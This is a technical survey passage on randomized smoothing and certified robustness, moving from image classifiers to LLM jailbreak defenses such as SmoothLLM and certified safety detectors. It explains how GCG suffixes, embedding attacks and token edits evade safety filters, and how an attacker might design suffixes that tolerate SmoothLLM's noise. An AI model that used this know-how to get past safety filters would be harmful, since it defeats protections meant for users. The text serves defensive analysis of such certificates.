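At t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the right side equals one half. So if μ is 1 percent and σ is 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's architecture or training. At least 99 percent lie within twice that distance, 0.47. These bounds are exact when the error set is a half-space, so for any other error set with the same μ, the typical noisy copy is at least as close to an error.

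The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the clean input. Suppose E contains every image more than 5.71 away from a CIFAR-10 image x. With σ = 0.1, about 1 percent of noisy copies fall in E, so μ is 1 percent. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x and therefore only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times farther than the half-space formula predicts.

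Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The networks were close to the limit set by the inequality, so they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors under noise.

Other theorems of this kind start from the errors a classifier makes on natural images without added noise, and depend on how natural images are spread through the space. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated that spread from data and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. More robust classifiers may therefore still be possible.

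### The same defect, or false comfort

Ford and colleagues interpret these results as showing that noise tests and adversarial tests measure the same defect. Part of their evidence is that networks trained on noisy images became moderately harder to attack, and that adversarial training reduced errors in noise. They also tested several published defenses that other researchers had already broken. None of these had improved performance in noise, so a noise test would have exposed their weakness without any attack.

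Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial task with practically unlimited data. They trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves to recognize whether a curve crosses itself. Its accuracy was 98.75 percent on unaltered images and 12.86 percent under a barely visible attack. Training with Gaussian noise made attacks over 90 percent less effective. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that were close to the true dividing line and hard for people too.

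Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reach a more worrying conclusion, which is that good performance in noise can hide how easy a network is to attack. They prove that if an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary, and chance picks a point from a ball of radius δ around it, the probability of an error is at most

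½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2).

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. For a ball with five times the radius of the smallest attack, the bound is about 3 × 10^−28, so no practical number of random draws would find the error.

In their ImageNet experiment, an attack fooled the network ResNet50 on 94.2 percent of images. They then gave each of these vulnerable images 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the size of the successful attack, and only 2.5 percent of the images produced even one error. Even that is far more than a flat boundary would predict, because the probability of an error from a random perturbation ten times the attack's size would then be at most about 10^−329. Either the boundaries bend toward the image or the attack missed closer errors.

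Noise training looked less promising on CIFAR-10 than in the curve experiment. Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations during training gave little protection and greatly reduced accuracy. The curve task had far more training data and accurate labels, and Kindermans and Staats found that success became harder as the dimension grew.

The two interpretations are compatible because they use the same relation, μ = Φ(−r/σ), in opposite directions. Suppose the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. Noise with σ = 0.1 produces an error in about one copy in 100, which gives the tester good reason to expect an error nearby. Noise with σ = 0.03 produces one in about 5 × 10^−15 of copies, so the tester sees none, even though the typical noisy copy is at a distance of 1.66, seven times as far away as the error. Seeing no errors under noise therefore doesn't show that none is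 nearby.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the discrepancy disappears. If typical inputs get closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, random perturbations keep causing errors at a steady rate. Noise tests therefore mislead mainly for classifiers that keep typical inputs some distance from the boundary, as a good classifier should.

### From pixels to tokens

The √d gap and the half-space formula are theorems about continuous inputs and flat boundaries. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so these results apply to them only by analogy. A discrete version of the isoperimetric argument is also a theorem, but it is much weaker for short texts.

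Suppose chance picks each of n tokens independently, and the resulting text falls in E with probability μ. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) shows that if μ stays fixed as n grows, changing a number of tokens of order √n is enough to turn a typical random text into an error. A standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, gives a version with explicit numbers. The average number of tokens that have to change is at most

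√(n ln(1/μ) / 2).

For 2,000 tokens and μ = 1 percent, the bound is 68 tokens, or 3.4 percent of the text. For 20 tokens and the same μ, it is almost 7 tokens, or about a third of the text. In the earlier suffix example, where n is 20 and μ is 10^−14, the bound is 18 of the 20 tokens, so it restricts very little.

This theorem concerns random texts, just as the Gaussian one concerns noisy images. It also applies to noisy copies of a real prompt, as long as the noise acts on each token independently. But if the noise replaces 5 percent of a 2,000-token prompt, a typical copy differs from the original in only about 100 places, so an error within 68 changes of that copy is not much closer to it than the original is. For images, the error was within 0.23 of the noisy copy, while the original was 5.54 away. The theorem doesn't cover prompts drawn from real users, because the words in a sentence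 depend on one another.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that an algorithm can find such a nearby error by testing one text after another for membership in E. This is a theorem about black-box attacks, but its practical value is limited for rare errors because the algorithm's running time is polynomial in 1/μ, and 1/μ is 10^14 in the suffix example.

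### Edits without a common scale

The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. A single edit can leave the meaning intact or reverse it. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison could count the whole text as different.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much different edits disturb GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used the model's average loss per token, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The loss was 3.92 for unaltered text. At a replacement rate of 5 percent, it rose by 0.3 when synonyms replaced words, by 0.9 when random tokens replaced tokens, and by 2.2 when random characters replaced characters, so no single σ could describe all three kinds of noise.

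The √d gap also depends on random changes canceling out. Random brightness changes cancel because some raise the classifier's total and others lower it, but random token replacements mostly push in one direction because nearly all of them make a sentence less natural. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found a related effect inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For many internal features, the average value over randomly altered prompts differed from the value for the original prompt. They derive certificates that include this shift, but only for random changes such as typing errors and altered formatting.

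Chan and colleagues also compared aimed and random edits directly. They chose positions at random and used gradients to list 50 replacement tokens likely to raise the loss at each one. They then tried all 50 and kept the most damaging. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. The table shows the rise in GPT-2's loss above 3.92:

| Maximum share of tokens replaced | Aimed replacements | Random replacements | Ratio |
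|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| 30 percent | 7.11 | 4.60 | 1.5 |

Aimed edits also did more damage than random ones in the five other small models tested, but the gap was far smaller than the factor of 55 that a flat boundary gives for CIFAR-10 images.

These ratios aren't evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find. The attack controlled only the replacement tokens, because the positions were random, and its goal was to make text unpredictable in general. A jailbreaker wants one particular kind of answer, which random edits may almost never produce. Judging how hard jailbreaks are to find would require comparing how many aimed edits and how many random ones it takes to turn a refusal into a harmful answer, which this experiment doesn't measure.

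The available proofs for text cover very few edits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to a safety detector built on GPT-4o and certifies it against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The certified distance is a lower limit, so the nearest error may be farther away.

Some evidence from language models links noise training to robustness against attack. Software can split the same text into tokens in several ways, and an attacker who controls the split can look for one that causes errors. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), such an attack reduced a small Llama model's accuracy from 94 percent to 6.1 percent. After fine-tuning on random splits, accuracy under attack was 69.6 percent. Random training helped a great deal against the same kind of change, though the attack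 still caused many errors. This result doesn't show whether such training helps against attacks that change the words.

### Embeddings and the layers behind them

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, where the isoperimetric inequality holds for Gaussian noise and any error set. But the nearby errors it guarantees are lists of numbers, and most such lists don't correspond to any token. Users can send only text, so they can reach only the embeddings of real tokens.

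Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimized a single embedding that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answers. When they replaced it with the embedding of the nearest real token, the effect disappeared, because the real token was farther away than the attack could tolerate. An error that is close in embedding space may therefore be out of reach for someone typing a prompt. The restriction to real tokens offers no general protection, however, since attacks such as GCG test real tokens throughout the search.

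The flat boundary may also be a poor description beyond the embeddings. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that activations, the lists of numbers passed from one layer to the next, lie in basins when they come from natural text. Basins are regions where later layers tend to correct small disturbances. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into separate basins along one direction. Pushing the activation of a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

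If this holds more widely, a model could behave the same under a lot of small random noise and still change its behavior after one well-chosen perturbation. But Finlayson and colleagues perturbed the activations directly, and they don't show which prompts would have the same effect. Their maps also varied from token to token, often with more than one basin, so a single distance to a boundary would not describe them.

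The defender runs the model and can set its embeddings and activations directly, while an outside attacker can only supply real tokens. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a defense that adds random noise, Gaussian in its simplest version, to the embeddings of the user's text. The defender can therefore choose the kind of noise for which the geometry is best understood.

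## How randomized smoothing turns noise into a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority or average output. If the model gives the same answer on nearly all the copies, a defender can prove that the majority answer stays the same for every input within a certain distance, including the one an attacker would choose. The guarantee covers only this smoothed model, not the original (base) model. The certified distances are large enough to be useful for images, but for prompts they amount to a few tokens.

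### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the standard version for images. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for the same method, but this one gives the largest radius that the measurements can support. To certify the decision on an image x, the defender takes five steps:

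1. Make copies of x and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Run the base model on 100 copies and take its most common answer as the provisional decision.
3. Run the base model on another 100,000 copies and count how often it gives that answer.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound on the clean score p_A, which is the true probability that the base model gives that answer on a noisy copy of x.
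5. If the bound is above one half, convert it into a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 4 is needed because a count is only an estimate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the model may give a different one on a few copies in a million. Cohen and colleagues accept a 0.1 percent risk that their bound is too high. If all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), or 0.99993 for 100,000 copies.

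### The worst base model that fits the measurements

Suppose an attacker changes the image x by a perturbation of size δ. The defender has tested the base model only on noisy copies of x, so they don't know its score on noisy copies of the attacked image. But the two distributions of noisy copies overlap, so a model that is right on almost all of the first can't be wrong on all of the second.

The lowest possible score after the attack is the one an opponent could get by designing the base model to make right answers as rare as possible among the copies of the attacked image. The only constraint is that the model must give the right answer on a share p_A of the copies of x. For every possible noisy image z, the opponent divides the probability that z arises from the attacked image by the probability that it arises from x. Right answers add least to the score where this ratio is low, so the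 opponent places them there, starting with the lowest ratio and stopping when they make up a share p_A of the copies of x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other design gives a lower score.

With Gaussian noise, the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary, perpendicular to the attack and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the center of the noise toward that boundary by δ, so the lowest possible score is

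p_adv = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ).

This stays above one half, and the majority answer stays the same, as long as δ is smaller than the certified radius

σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With a clean score of 99 percent and σ = 0.1, a change of size 0.2 leaves a score of at least 63 percent, so the decision holds. A change of size 0.3 could reduce the score to 25 percent. The certified radius is 0.23. The bound holds for every change of a given size, so it applies however the attacker searches, even if they know the model, the noise level and the whole procedure.

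Extra copies add little to the radius. If every copy gets the same answer, the certified radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies, 3.8σ with 100,000, and 4.3σ with a million. Adding more noise can increase the radius, but it also makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a smoothed model with σ = 0.25 classified 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy dropped to 44 percent, and 12 percent of images had a radius of at least 3. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white or shift 1,000 pixel values by about 3 percent of the full range.

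Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Classifying it without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but a vote over so few copies can be too close to decide. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can push the score close to one half and make the system abstain often. A safety filter would have to treat an abstention as a refusal.

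### One distance for two models

If every answer other than the majority one counts as an error, the noise error rate μ is 1 − p_A, so the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance in the half-space formula. This distance is an upper bound on how far a typical noisy copy is from the base model's nearest error, and a lower bound on how far x itself is from the smoothed model's nearest error.

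The two statements are compatible because they concern different models and measure from different points. The base model may still have an error right next to x. In the panda example from Ford and colleagues, the nearest error found was 0.024 from the original picture. Even if the network had misclassified 1 percent of all noisy copies at their noise level of σ = 0.08, smoothing would have certified a radius of 0.19, nearly eight times as large. The error at 0.024 would remain in the base network, but it would take up too small a share of the noise to change the vote. A service that certified the smoothed model but answered users with the base model would have no guarantee.

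### Packing noisy prompts into a knapsack

The Neyman–Pearson argument also works for text, with a different kind of noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues apply it to safety detectors in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. A detector scores a prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Here x is a harmful prompt that the detector recognizes, and the attacker replaces up to d of its tokens to evade detection. The clean score p_A is the detector's average score over noisy copies of x, and p_adv is the lowest average that any such attack could produce. The defender picks a threshold τ and certifies x against up to d token replacements if p_adv is at least τ.

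Chen and colleagues describe the search for the worst detector as a knapsack problem, in which someone chooses which items to pack based on their weight and value. Each possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability that noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that noise produces it from the attacked prompt. The opponent has to pack a total weight of exactly p_A with as little value as possible. The best strategy is to pack the items with the least value per unit of weight first, which is the Neyman–Pearson rule again. The opponent can pack part of an item because a detector can give a text a score such as 0.4.

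Listing every noisy text would be hopeless, but masking reduces the problem to two groups. Suppose the defender replaces each token with a blank mask with probability β, independently of the others, and the attacker has changed d tokens. A noisy copy falls into one of two groups:

- The masks cover all d changed positions. This has probability β^d. Nothing in the copy reveals whether it came from the original or the attacked prompt, so it is equally likely under both, and its value equals its weight.
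- At least one changed position is visible. This has probability 1 − β^d. A copy of the original prompt then shows a token that a copy of the attacked prompt can't have in that position, so the item has weight but no value.

The opponent packs the worthless items first. They can account for up to 1 − β^d of the clean score, and only the rest has to come from copies that the two prompts share. Therefore

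p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

If the right side is negative, the bound gives no guarantee. With β = 0.1 and d = 2, the right side is p_A − 0.99. After two changes, the bound guarantees an average score of only 0.01 for a detector with a perfect clean score of 1, and it gives no guarantee for one with a clean score of 0.98.

This can happen with a simple detector that flags a prompt unless a wrong token is visible in either of two particular positions. It flags every noisy copy of the original prompt, so its clean score is perfect. After the attacker changes both tokens, it flags a copy only when masks cover both positions, which happens 1 percent of the time.

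Gaussian noise gives much better results because its clouds overlap more. Two clouds whose centers are one σ apart share about 62 percent of their probability. Under masking with β = 0.1, the overlap is 10 percent after one changed token, 1 percent after two and 0.1 percent after three.

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound for noise that replaces tokens with other tokens chosen at random. For the same clean score and the usual noise levels, this bound is at least as strong as the one for masking, but the two are nearly identical with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Random replacement can turn any prompt into any other text of the same length, so a clean score of exactly 1 would mean that the detector flags every text and no attack could succeed. This advantage is only theoretical, because no number of samples can establish a score of exactly 1, and a detector that flags every text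 would be useless.

### What "certified" means at a tiny threshold

A majority vote, which sets the threshold τ to 1/2, can't certify even one changed token under masking with β = 0.1, because the guaranteed score is at most 0.1. Chen and colleagues instead use a threshold of 4.6 × 10^−5.

They derived this number by running the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of ordinary, harmless chat questions. If it flagged none of a question's copies, they could be 99 percent confident that it would flag less than 4.6 × 10^−5 of them, or about one in 22,000. They used this limit as the threshold, so the smoothed detector counts a prompt as harmful if its average score is at least 4.6 × 10^−5.

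A certificate at this threshold guarantees only that at least one in 22,000 noisy copies of an attacked prompt looks harmful to the detector. At that rate, a filter that checks ten copies and blocks the prompt if any looks harmful has about a 0.05 percent chance of catching the attack. It would need about 15,000 copies for an even chance and 100,000 for a 99 percent chance. The actual rate may be far higher, but the certificate doesn't establish that.

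Even with this threshold, the certificate requires extremely high clean scores. Solving the masking bound for d gives the largest number of changed tokens it can cover:

| Clean score p_A | Certified tokens, β = 0.1 | Certified tokens, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9999 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |

A majority vote on images can certify a radius of a quarter of σ with a clean score of 0.6, but for prompts at β = 0.1, a clean score of 0.9 is too low to certify even one token. Even a perfect detector can certify at most four tokens at β = 0.1 and seven at β = 0.25.

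Because small differences in the clean score matter so much, Chen and colleagues ran a million noisy copies of every harmful prompt. In a comparison covering three detectors under masking, using only 10,000 copies reduced the average radius from 1.64 tokens to 1.39. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs. Each certificate has up to a 1 percent chance that its bound on the clean score is too high, and they did not correct for testing 50 prompts.

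The results also depend heavily on the threshold. In the same comparison, raising τ to 0.001 lowered the average radius to 1.15 tokens. The radius fell to 0.89 at τ = 0.01 and to zero at τ = 0.1. But a low threshold could cause false alarms, since noise may occasionally make a harmless question look harmful. Chen and colleagues checked for false alarms on the same questions they used to set the threshold, so they have no independent estimate of how often the filter would block ordinary users.

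### Detecting harm or certifying answers

Certifying a model's answers would be more useful than certifying a detector's verdict. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that smoothing is well understood for models that output labels, but a language model outputs a sequence of words. They get around this by sorting the finished answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. Chen and colleagues describe a similar approach, where a judge labels each answer and the clean score is the share of safe ones.

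The bound for text is so weak that such a certificate is almost useless. If β = 0.1 and a model answers safely on every noisy copy of the original prompt, then after an attacker changes one token, the model is guaranteed to answer safely on only 10 percent of the noisy copies. It could give harmful answers on the other 90 percent.

A detector can work with a weak bound because harmless prompts trigger almost no alarms, so even a rare alarm is informative, whereas a chatbot has to be safe nearly every time. Chen and colleagues therefore certify detectors in their experiments. Their guarantee doesn't cover the whole system, and it doesn't help with a harmful request that the detector fails to recognize in the first place.

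### Certified radii on AdvBench

The detectors in these experiments are general-purpose language models instructed to label a request as safe or unsafe. Before the detector reads a noisy copy, another language model tries to repair the text. The theorem allows any base model, so the repair step and the detector together count as the base model.

Chen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The average of 2.02 tokens mentioned earlier for the GPT-4o detector comes from random replacement on the whole prompt with β = 0.1. With masking, the average was 2.00. For a detector built on the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.54 with random replacement and 1.82 with masking. Chen and colleagues also certified a detector with character-level noise like that of SmoothLLM. For GPT-4o, its radius was 3.84, measured in characters rather than tokens.

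For suffix attacks, they left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, appended padding, and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token. For the Llama-3-8B detector, not GPT-4o, the average radius was 6.41 tokens under random replacement and 6.57 under masking. The radius is measured in replaced tokens within the noisy region, so it doesn't mean that the detector can withstand any six-token suffix. The optimized attacks in the same paper use 20-token suffixes, about three times as many tokens as the certificate covers.

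Longer prompts are still subject to the limits in the table. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times so that its key words were more likely to survive the noise. For Llama-3-8B under masking, this raised the average radius from 1.82 to 3.88 tokens at β = 0.1, where the limit for a perfect clean score is 4, and from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens at β = 0.25, where the limit is 7.

### The cost of more noise

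According to the table, a larger β should certify more tokens, but this assumes that the clean score stays the same. In practice, more noise hides more of what the detector needs to see. The average radii for Llama-3-8B under masking therefore move in opposite directions, depending on where the attacker may make changes:

| β | Changes anywhere in the prompt | Changes only after the first ten tokens |
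|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 12.35 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

Consider changes anywhere in the prompt, and suppose that the harm in a request depends on two words. If masks cover both, the detector has nothing left to recognize, unless it guesses the missing words from context. This happens with probability β², so the clean score can't exceed 1 − β². Putting that into the masking bound gives a guarantee of

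p_adv ≥ β^d − β²,

which is zero when d is 2. However the defender sets β, the certificate covers at most one changed token. This partly reflects language itself, since replacing a word or two can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

The unlimited radius in the last row of the table isn't a good result either, because at β = 1 the noise erases everything after the tenth token. Changes to that text can't affect the detector's output, even when the text contains a harmful request or turns an alarming opening into an innocent question. Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.25 as their default for suffixes but don't present it as the best setting in general.

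### Tight, but only for what the defender measured

The Gaussian and knapsack bounds are both tight when the defender knows only the base model's clean score. No method can then guarantee a higher score after the attack, because some base model with that clean score does exactly as badly as the bound allows. The detector that depended on two particular tokens was one example. For images, a base model with a flat boundary is another, and its decision changes just beyond the certified radius.

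Real detectors probably don't behave like the one the opponent designs, so an attack just outside the certified radius may well fail. The bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on p_A. A more efficient solver wouldn't help, and more samples would only make the estimate of p_A more accurate. If a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the opponent can't pack part of an item. This may improve the bound slightly, but the exact calculation is impractical for language models.

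A much stronger certificate requires more information about the model. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the detector's score around several reference prompts instead of one, which would rule out many of the strange detectors that the opponent can now choose. Another option is to establish a limit on how quickly the score can change. Both ideas make the calculation harder, and Chen and colleagues leave them for future work.

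### Other edits and finer distances

The bounds of Chen and colleagues cover only replaced tokens. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) also handles insertions and deletions, using noise that deletes tokens at random. If two texts differ by one inserted word, deleting that word makes them identical, so the two texts share some noisy copies. The method deletes a larger share of the tokens in long texts, which tolerate more deletion, and it also finds the worst case by solving a knapsack problem.

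On four text-classification tasks, Huang and colleagues increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That may correspond to only about five extra edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 200 tokens, allowing one more replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

*CluCERT* (2025) adds noise by replacing words with synonyms, which it finds using a dictionary database and embedding similarity. The noisy copies keep more of the original meaning than copies made by masking or random replacement, and generating them requires no calls to a language model.

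Counting changed tokens also treats a swap between near-synonyms the same as a swap between unrelated words. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) addresses this by keeping a random subset of the tokens and adding Gaussian noise to embeddings. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far each change moves the embedding. For suffix attacks, it pads the prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens, so that adding a suffix amounts to replacing padding. Measuring embedding distance helps most against small changes of meaning, but an attack such as GCG can choose any token in the vocabulary, including tokens far from the original in embedding space.

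### Text and images together

Some models accept images along with text, and a harmless caption can become hateful next to a harmless picture. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, show that a defender can't simply combine a certificate for the text with another for the image, because both attacks reduce the same margin. Suppose a text change alone could lower a score from 0.95 to 0.6, and an image change alone could do the same. Either change would leave a majority in place, but together they might lower the score to 0.25.

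Their hybrid certificate solves the worst-case problem for both changes at once, and the Gaussian noise on the image simplifies the mathematics. With text alone, many noisy copies share the same ratio, so the opponent's cutoff can fall in the middle of a large group of tied copies. The image noise spreads the ratios out, which leaves a single cutoff that a computer can find quickly.

Delattre and colleagues tested a safety detector on pairs of text and image that it classified as safe separately but unsafe together. They used the same threshold as Chen and colleagues and compared the methods on 100 pairs for which at least one method produced a certificate. For suffix attacks, covering both inputs weakened the guarantee only slightly. The average image radius was 3.76 with one changed token, against 3.99 with no text changes, and the average text budget was 3.07 tokens, against 3.26 for smoothing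 the text alone. For changes anywhere in the text, the average text budget fell from 1.02 tokens to 0.33.

The low threshold contributes a large part of the image radius. For any threshold τ, the Gaussian radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

and at τ = 4.6 × 10^−5 the second term adds 3.91σ. A clean score of only 50 percent, for which a majority vote certifies nothing, is then enough for a radius of 3.91σ. When Delattre and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with changes of exactly the certified size, it labeled about 74 percent of noisy copies safe on average. The attack would have won a majority vote. To violate the certificate, it would have needed more than 99.995 percent.

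### A larger radius with a faulty condition

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii for text. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides a random subset of the user's tokens, leaves the system prompt and chat formatting unchanged, and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. They fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts so that it learns to recognize harmful requests from fragments. With 70 percent of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

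The masking argument shows that no certificate based on the clean score alone can cover even one changed token at this setting. A base model could refuse a prompt unless a token other than the original is visible in one particular position. It would then refuse every noisy copy of the original prompt. After the attacker changes that token, the model would refuse only the 30 percent of copies in which the token is hidden, so a single change reverses the vote.

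The mistake is in the theorem's statement. Let ρ be the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden. The proof correctly shows that the winning answer's lead over the other answer must exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires a lead of only more than 1 − 2ρ, and the certification algorithm uses this much weaker condition. A lead can't exceed 1, so the correct condition requires ρ to be above one half. With only 10 percent of the tokens visible, that allows at most six changed tokens, but Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was 34.2 percent with 10 percent of the tokens visible, compared with 68.3 percent with 90 percent visible.

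Their measurements against actual attacks don't depend on the theorem. With 70 percent of the tokens visible, the defense reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2 percent to 1.2 percent. This result is evidence that the defense stops the GCG prompts they tried, but it provides no certified radius.

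## Certificates that assume the attack is fragile

The certificates for replaced tokens hold against every attack within their budget, but that budget is only a few tokens. SmoothLLM, a defense by Robey and colleagues, can block a 96-character suffix more than 99 percent of the time, according to its formula. The formula covers a much longer attack because it assumes that the suffix stops working when a few of its characters change. The attacker writes the suffix and can therefore influence whether that assumption is true.

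### Altered copies and a vote

SmoothLLM works as a wrapper around any model that accepts text, including a closed one. For each incoming prompt, it takes four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually fewer than 20, and randomly alter a share q of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model and collect the responses.
3. Use the function JB to label each response as a jailbreak or not.
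4. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of noise. Swap noise replaces characters at random positions with random characters, insert noise adds random characters after random positions, and patch noise replaces one run of consecutive characters. The noise covers the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one.

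The fourth step can return a response that JB has labeled a jailbreak. In the GCG experiments, JB was only a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any response without one of them counted as a jailbreak, so SmoothLLM was in effect counting refusals. Normal answers to normal questions also lack these phrases, so a system that blocked responses whenever the majority were labeled jailbreaks would never answer anyone.

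The design is based on the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. Without a defense, the suffixes jailbroke Vicuna on 98 percent of goals and Llama 2 on 51 percent. Randomly changing a tenth of the suffix's characters reduced the success rate to below 1 percent for some kinds of noise.

### The formula, step by step

Robey and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. Suppose a suffix S jailbreaks the model when attached to a request G. S is k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of S are changed. With k = 5, the attack still works after a change to any four characters but fails after a change to any five.

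Suppose the whole prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix. Swap noise picks M positions at random, where M is qm rounded down. The number of picked positions that fall in the suffix, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls turn up in a handful drawn from an urn. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n,

Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

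(Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) as the first factor, which is a slip. For a three-character prompt with a one-character suffix and two picked positions, their version gives a "probability" of 4/3 that the noise hits the suffix. The right answer is 2/3.)

A picked character doesn't always change, because the random replacement matches the original with probability 1/v in an alphabet of v characters. If i picked positions fall in the suffix, the probability that at least k of them really change is

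β(i) = Σ C(i, ℓ) × ((v − 1)/v)^ℓ × (1/v)^(i − ℓ), summed over ℓ from k to i.

The per-copy blocking probability is then

α = Σ Pr[X = i] × β(i), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

Each copy gets fresh noise, so the N copies behave like N tosses of a coin that lands on "blocked" with probability α. SmoothLLM blocks the attack when at least half of the tosses do:

Pr[blocked] = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

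The average prompt that Robey and colleagues generated for Llama 2 had 168 characters, with 96 in the suffix, and their alphabet had 100 characters. With N = 10, the formulas give:

| k | α at q = 5% | Blocked | α at q = 10% | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | nearly 100% | over 0.999 | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.99 | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0.009 | nearly 0% | 0.79 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.41 | 39% |

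At q = 5 percent, the noise picks eight characters in the whole prompt, and on average fewer than five of them are in the suffix. A suffix that tolerates seven changes succeeds almost every time. Doubling the noise stops that suffix, but one that tolerates nine changes would still usually succeed.

The derivation's second assumption is that altering the request G makes no difference. The definition of k-instability keeps G intact, but SmoothLLM alters it along with the suffix. A garbled request may make the attack fail, which would help the defender, or produce a confused reply that the phrase list counts as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues saw the latter when q was too high. The model returned a complaint about "unrelated words and symbols", which JB scored as a success for the attacker.

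### When more copies help

The vote amplifies whatever tendency the single copies have, as the formula shows for a few values of α:

| α | Blocked with N = 10 | Blocked with N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 3% |

With more copies, the share of blocked ones tends to get closer to α. Adding copies therefore makes the vote more reliable if α is above one half, but makes the attacker more likely to win if α is below one half. At α = 0.4, exact ties, which count as blocked, contribute 20 percentage points of the 37 percent. Breaking ties with a coin toss would reduce the total to 27 percent.

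A working jailbreak always succeeds against a single unaltered query, so a defender might still prefer the 37 percent chance of blocking it. But going from ten copies to a hundred would then take ten times as much computation and remove most of the protection. A defender who doesn't know α can't tell whether adding copies will help or hurt.

### SmoothLLM against attacks of its time

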